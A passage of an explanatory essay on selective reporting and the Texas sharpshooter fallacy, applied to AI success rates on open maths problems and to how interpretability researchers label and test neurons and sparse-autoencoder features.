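They report these results separately because "five of 68" and "two of 68" measure different things. A problem counts towards the five if any attempt at it succeeded. Suppose a model has a one in three chance of solving a problem each time it tries. After three independent tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (2/3)^3, or about 70 percent. The same arithmetic produces false positives when a researcher tests many hypotheses, but here the extra successes are genuine, because Lean has checked them. The extra attempts instead inflate the apparent success rate. The five solutions also cost more than $220,000 in computing, or $44,000 each, compared with about $10,000 each in the benchmark run.

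GPT-6 Astra's two successes were probably not luck. After the original run, it solved problem 74 in all five further attempts and problem 126 in all three, always for less than $300. Its overall success rate is much less certain. Two successes in 68 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 10 percent for problems of this kind. The gap of two successes to zero is also too small on its own to show that GPT-6 Astra is better than the other four models, although all four failed on both problems it solved every time.

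### First Proof and newer scores

First Proof, a project run by a group of mathematicians, also fixes its problems in advance, but its contributors have already solved them without publishing the solutions. Every problem is therefore known to be solvable and of known difficulty, which nobody can guarantee for an open conjecture. In February 2026, OpenAI tried all ten problems in the first batch. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* lists at least five of the ten attempts as probably correct, so readers can see how many problems it tried as well as how many it probably solved.

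For the second batch, the organizers ran four AI systems themselves, using models available in late May. Thirty expert referees graded the 39 submissions without knowing who had produced them, and seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. That rate is much higher than 3 percent, but the contributors had already found short proofs for these problems, while Bloom chose his partly because mathematicians had tried and failed to solve them for decades. The total of seven also combines the successes of all four systems, so each system may have solved fewer.

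Later scores on the same batch are higher, but the grading was different. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports ten passes for its own system, Ansatz, and four to seven for three others. An AI verifier passed nine of Ansatz's solutions, and the tenth pass was for a partial result. These figures don't show how much of the rise since May comes from better systems and how much from easier marking.

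The choice of grader matters just as much in *OpenProblemBench* (2026), a fixed set of 82 open problems on which several AI models reviewed the solutions. A GPT reviewer gave GPT-6 Astra its highest count, 15 solutions, and credited the Chinese model Qwen3.8-Max with 2. A Qwen reviewer gave GPT-6 Astra its lowest count, 9, and credited Qwen3.8-Max with 6.

Progress on Bloom's list has also been quick. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems between them had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The count is a good measure of how fast mathematics is moving, but it isn't a success rate for any model, because it includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, and nobody knows how many attempts were made.

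### One proof or a success rate

A single correct proof establishes that an AI can solve a particular problem, however many attempts failed before it. A p-value, by contrast, loses its meaning if the researcher searched through many results to find it. Chance is not a serious alternative explanation for a correct proof, since random text does not add up to one. The claim that an AI solved the problem can still fail for other reasons: the proof may be wrong, it may address a different problem from the one posed, the solution may already be published, or a person may have supplied the main idea.

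A claim that AI solves problems of a certain kind needs to include how many such problems it attempted. Claims about cost also need to account for failures. GPT-6 Astra's solution to problem 74 in the benchmark run cost $218, but the expected cost of getting one solution, to whichever of Bloom's 68 conjectures, was about $10,000 because it included the failed attempts.

The major proofs of autumn 2026 establish the first claim for some of the hardest problems in mathematics, regardless of how many failed attempts went undisclosed. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carried a million-dollar prize. In October, an OpenAI model proved that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously been unable to exclude zeros from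 any strip of fixed width.

These solutions are much weaker evidence of how AI would do on the next problem somebody poses. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing for Navier–Stokes (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026), and few problems will get that kind of effort.

The October result on the zeta function was part of a release that did include the number of problems attempted. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised to provide that number, along with estimates of the computing used. The company had given its model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372 of them (9.3 percent). But Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63 percent of the 372 were full solutions, which puts the rate of full solutions at about 6 percent.

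Solving even 6 percent of hard open problems would have seemed extraordinary at the start of the year, when success rates of 1 to 2 percent came mostly from easy problems. The two figures don't show a trend because the problems were different. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, but the famous zeta function proof did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure, so that average shouldn't be used to estimate how much thinking it took.

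In July 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medalist who was about to join OpenAI, predicted that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) accepts that many of the AI proofs are correct but denies that they justify this prediction. This objection is logically right, because a list of solved problems doesn't show what share of mathematics AI can solve. But the objection gives no reason to expect progress to stop, and a run of proofs this strong should still raise anyone's estimate of what AI will do next.

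### Failures picked out afterwards

People who want to belittle AI can make the same mistake in reverse. In *The Edge of Mathematics*, Wong's February 2026 interview in The Atlantic, Tao described a large crowd who badly want AI success stories and "an equal and opposite crowd" who want to dismiss all progress.

A reader's comment on Marcus's newsletter shows how skeptics can also commit the fallacy. The reader called an important finding by a chatbot yet another confirmation that language models retrieve text and do not reason, arguing that if they could reason in general, they would have solved all the Erdős problems. No mathematician, including Erdős, has met that standard. It counts any success as a failure while a single problem remains open, so the reader has painted the target around the misses. The comment also reasonably asked what the success rate was.

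Marcus was right that the October 2025 announcement misled people. But *Erdosgate* also cites OpenAI's 2019 claim that its robot had solved the Rubik's cube, which Marcus considers misleading too, and concludes that "some things never change". Two announcements made six years apart and chosen because they were bad can't show how often the company's claims hold up, which would require a count of all its claims.

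GPT-6 Astra's 66 unsuccessful attempts on Bloom's list are better evidence of a limit, because Bloom chose the conjectures before anyone knew which ones the model would fail to solve. But they show a limit only at $300 a problem, on a list he picked for its difficulty.

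## Meanings read into neurons and features

Interpretability researchers try to explain how neural networks work from the inside. They usually infer what a part of a network means from the inputs that activate it. A computer can check a proof in Lean, but nobody has an answer key for checking these inferences.

### How a neuron gets its label

A neuron is a small unit inside a network that outputs a number, its activation, for each piece of input. Many neurons respond to things that seem unrelated, so researchers also look for features, which are directions or patterns in the activations of many neurons that each stand for one concept. They usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct the first network's activations from a large set of features while using only a few at a time. Researchers can instead start from a property, such as whether a film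 review is positive, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict it from the activations.

To label a neuron or feature, a researcher collects the texts that activate it most and names what they have in common. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature that activates on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", which would get the label "mathematics", and one that activates on "freind", "adress" and "recieve", which would get the label "typos". A sparse autoencoder typically has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, too many to inspect by hand, so researchers have language models write the labels and often score them too.

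If someone writes a label for a neuron or feature to fit its strongest activations, citing that fit as evidence for the label is the Texas sharpshooter fallacy. Any twenty texts are likely to have something in common, and a person or model asked to find it will usually come up with an answer. To test the label, researchers have to apply it to other inputs and check whether the neuron or feature activates when, and only when, the concept appears.

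Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn that judging such examples by eye invites cherry-picking and can work like a Rorschach test, in which researchers see what they already believe. They also repeat the example of a neuron that responds to random noise, like static on a television. A method that computes the ideal image for this neuron may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like static.

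### Labels tried on other text

In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in BERT, an early language model from Google. A neuron could seem to stand for one simple concept in one collection of text and a different concept in another. Each dataset produced its own cluster of examples to draw a target around. Combinations of neurons had the same problem. Bolukbasi and colleagues traced it partly to the geometry of BERT's internal representations and partly to the narrow range of English sentences in common text collections. They recommended testing any proposed meaning on several datasets. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists this result among the reasons researchers turned away from single neurons.

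Two years later, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write explanations for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. To score each explanation, they had GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activations on ten passages and measured how well the predictions correlated with the real activations. About 1,700 explanations scored at least 0.8.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of these top explanations on new sentences. When a sentence contained something the explanation covered, the neuron activated only 64 percent of the time. Only half of the neuron's activations were on text the explanation covered. One neuron labelled "days of the week" activated on a mention of Wednesday but not on one of Thursday, and it also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

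The explanations did contain information, since they predicted essentially nothing when paired with random neurons. The test was also strict, because it counted any activation above zero, while the explanations describe the strongest activations. But the explanations tested were the top 0.6 percent by GPT-4's own score.

The scores were high because the scoring tested each label almost entirely on the examples that had suggested it. Five of the ten passages contained the neuron's strongest activations, and the other five were random. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about 2001, but the score will reflect this only if one of the five random passages mentions 2001. If one passage in a thousand does, the chance of that is 1 − 0.999^5, or about 0.5 percent.

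Huang and colleagues also tested whether the network uses the neurons as their labels imply. They gave the model a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is", but replaced a neuron's activation with the value it takes when the year is 2000. If that neuron represents the year, the model should answer 2001. On most of their tasks, altering neurons chosen for their GPT-4 explanations had about as much effect as altering neurons chosen at random, although neurons for numbers did better. They found no task where changing a single neuron altered the model's behaviour in the expected way.

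### Experts check 16,384 features

Kim and colleagues published a newer test in November 2026, of features from a sparse autoencoder trained on Google's Gemma-2-9b. Their system, DECODE, shows an expert twenty texts that activate a feature, from weakly to strongly, along with explanations by three language models. Three interpretability researchers used it to sort 16,384 features and judged 45 to 51 percent to be well explained. Most of the rest, about 45 percent of the total, activated on texts with no coherent pattern, so no label would have been right.

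These percentages are rough. Each expert gave a final verdict by hand on only 85 to 106 features, and a classifier extended their judgments to the others. The classifier's verdicts were much less reliable than the experts' own on a set of 233 features that one of the researchers labelled with help from Claude Opus 4.8. Kim and colleagues also tried cutoffs on the automatic scores, without an expert. These did almost as well overall as a single expert's session, but they misclassified 58 percent of the incoherent features as well explained. The experts' sessions correctly identified 67 to 87 percent of those features.

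Labels could influence the experts too. One expert read the machine-written descriptions before the examples. This expert rejected the description "missing" for one feature after finding few matches, then accepted it after noticing phrases such as "citation omitted". The expert reversed three verdicts in this way. Kim and colleagues blame anchoring, and recommend that people look for a pattern in the examples before they see anyone else's suggestion. Another expert wanted to type in new text to see whether a feature would activate, but the system didn't allow it.

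Some bad labels look fine until someone compares two features. For example, one feature activated on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. Each feature had a reasonable description, but the boundary between them was arbitrary.

### Meanings in networks that have learned nothing

A null model is a system known to lack what researchers are looking for, so it shows how good a result their method can produce by itself. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on null models made by replacing those parameters with random numbers. They then had a language model label 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the labels. In many settings,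 the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones, especially among the larger models. The scores did measure something, because they fell to near chance when the researchers fed a trained model meaningless noise in place of each word.

The scores probably measured something quite simple. A random network still passes along information about which word it received, so a feature can activate on one particular word and be correctly labeled with that word, but the label doesn't show what the network learned. Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the scores had missed. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in random models they kept responding to only one or a few.

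*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this kind of comparison into a general test. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Standard software found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotional content. The neuroscientists had deliberately not corrected for multiple comparisons among the many spots.

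The AI version starts with a score for how well an explanation fits the real network, such as the accuracy of a probe. The researcher then makes B randomized copies of the network, applies the same method to each, and calculates

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

If none of 100 copies matches the real network, p is 1/101, or just under 0.01. With 20 copies, the lowest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048. The added 1s count the real network among the candidates, so a researcher can't get a p-value of zero by making only a few copies.

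The paper reports three probe experiments, each using 100 randomized copies of the network. In the first, probes used BERT's activations to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Probes on every layer did far better than guessing, but no layer's result was statistically distinguishable from those of the randomized copies. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since its later layers were beginning to outperform the copies and a better test might separate them. But doing better than guessing was not evidence of learning, because probes on the randomized copies, which had learned nothing, also did better than guessing.

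In the second experiment, the probes identified parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. Only BERT's middle layers beat the randomized copies, and by a much smaller margin than they beat a simple baseline. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it was already in the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words when they enter the network.

The third experiment revisited a well-known claim that language models contain a map of the world. Probes were used to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m. The randomized copies in this experiment kept the trained embeddings and randomized only the layers after them. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45 percent of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38 percent by the last layer, and the late layers of the trained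 model did better than the random ones by about 25 standard deviations. The results support a weaker version of the claim. The network does build up its representation of geography as it processes a place name, but much of the information is already in the embeddings.

### When two explanations fit equally well

A correction for multiple comparisons, such as Bonferroni's, was enough for the salmon because the spots in its brain were coincidences. It wouldn't help with the sentiment probes, where the error was comparing their accuracy with guessing. The randomized copies preserve some information about the words, so the probes' accuracy would stay well above guessing even with more data or a stricter threshold.

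Even comparison with a randomized network can't settle every case. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a tiny network whose input X is either 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X. The output is 1 if either unit is 1, so the output always equals X.

Suppose a network has two units, A and B, and its output stays right when either one alone is switched off. One researcher switches off B and concludes that A produces the output. Another switches off A and concludes that B does. Both explanations predict the output perfectly, and neither researcher has tested many hypotheses or been misled by chance. Collecting more examples won't distinguish the explanations, and neither will choosing the simplest one, because they are equally simple. The published explanation depends on which unit the researcher happened to switch off.

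A different intervention, setting A to 1 while X is 0, does separate them. The network outputs 1, but the theory that only B matters predicts 0. Setting B to 1 while X is 0 likewise refutes the theory that only A matters, which leaves the correct explanation that either unit is sufficient. It is obvious which intervention to try in this example, but usually not in a large network with many overlapping routes.

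### What can rescue a label

Researchers can still test a label on inputs that had no part in suggesting it, as Huang and colleagues did. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) do something similar for image networks. They derive labels from the images that activate a neuron most, then use an image generator to make new images from each label and measure how reliably these activate the neuron. For one neuron, the most activating images suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The new images of curly coats had an activation rate of 0.98, compared with 0.26 for those of beards.

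Across one network, the new method's labels had an average activation rate of 86 percent, against 58 percent for the best earlier method. This probably overstates the new method's advantage, because the method also uses the activation rate to discard bad labels. Measuring the activation rate is still a much better test than asking whether a label describes the pictures it came from.

Interventions can test whether the network uses a neuron for the purpose in its label, but their results can mislead. Switching off a part that matters may change nothing because another part compensates, and altering a part can activate a pathway that the network doesn't normally use.

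Some labels are meant only as suggestions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, which is meant to find hypotheses, from its proposed standards. Leavitt and Morcos likewise encourage researchers to start from intuition, provided they turn it into a falsifiable claim. This is reasonable, and Herbst found a real cause of cancer this way, starting from eight patients. The exemption no longer applies once someone reports what share of a network's neurons they understand.

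### The claim that most neurons make sense

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90 percent of the neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7 percent or so have two related jobs. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had started the OpenAI labelling project that Huang and colleagues tested. That project had found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

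Better models and tools may account for much of this change, but the standard for success also matters. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and notes that the percentage depends on how weak an activation must be to be ignored and on what counts as one thing. Researchers who make these choices differently can get different percentages from the same data, a problem known as the garden of forking paths.

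The biggest concern is how to decide whether two meanings are related. Cammarata argues that neurons grow offshoots, giving the example of a neuron that detected the letters "iy" and came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This is plausible, and watching a neuron during training can support it. But someone who already knows two meanings can often think of a link between them. A fair test would mix pairs of meanings from the same neuron with pairs from different neurons, and ask judges who don't know the source which pairs are related. If the judges accepted most of the pairs from different neurons, the 90 percent figure would mean little.

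Cammarata has a similar complaint about the opposing view, that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons because they run out of room. The best-known example was a car feature that seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons in an image network. Cammarata helped find it in 2019 and never saw another example of its kind. A single case, picked because it was striking, was weak support for a theory about networks in general.

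Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), includes some of the right checks. It compares neurons with random directions in the network as a null model, and uses descriptions of the neurons to predict when they will activate. It concludes that neurons are predictable and that short descriptions are enough. A good prediction on new text is much stronger evidence than a judge's opinion that a neuron has a single function, but the result still depends on the text, as it did with BERT. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate what models will do in situations that nobody has tried.

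Tigges and colleagues also argue that only a few neurons matter at a time. Keeping only the strongest 7.8 percent of the neurons they tested raised one model's prediction error by just 2.9 percent. inneratom-ai (2026) objected in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that this result came from a single model, and tested 23. To stay within the same error limit, the smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9 percent of its neurons and the largest needed 21.5 percent, which was still about twenty times as many neurons. Earlier that year, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as the features from sparse autoencoders. That is a good reason to study neurons directly, but a neuron or feature can be one of the few that matter and still have the wrong label.

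At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap checked neuron labels by looking at what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. They tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their output to other layers. One neuron in a Llama model activates for a password-cracking tool and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it pushes the model towards the word "John", as in John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. An automatic description based on the neuron's inputs didn't mention John.

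They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. This claim is better supported than Cammarata's 90 percent, but it is narrower, because a neuron could contribute one concept in one case and an unrelated one in another without ever contributing both at once. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, which fits with Huang's failure to change a model's behaviour through one neuron.

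In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap put labels to practical use. They chose neurons by what activated them and what they contributed, then tested them as detectors of harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using the neurons to steer models' behaviour also worked about as well as trained methods. A label made up to fit a few examples would be unlikely to succeed in this way. But Shone and Dunlap picked neurons that looked suitable for the job, so the results don't show how many of the others have a label that would work.
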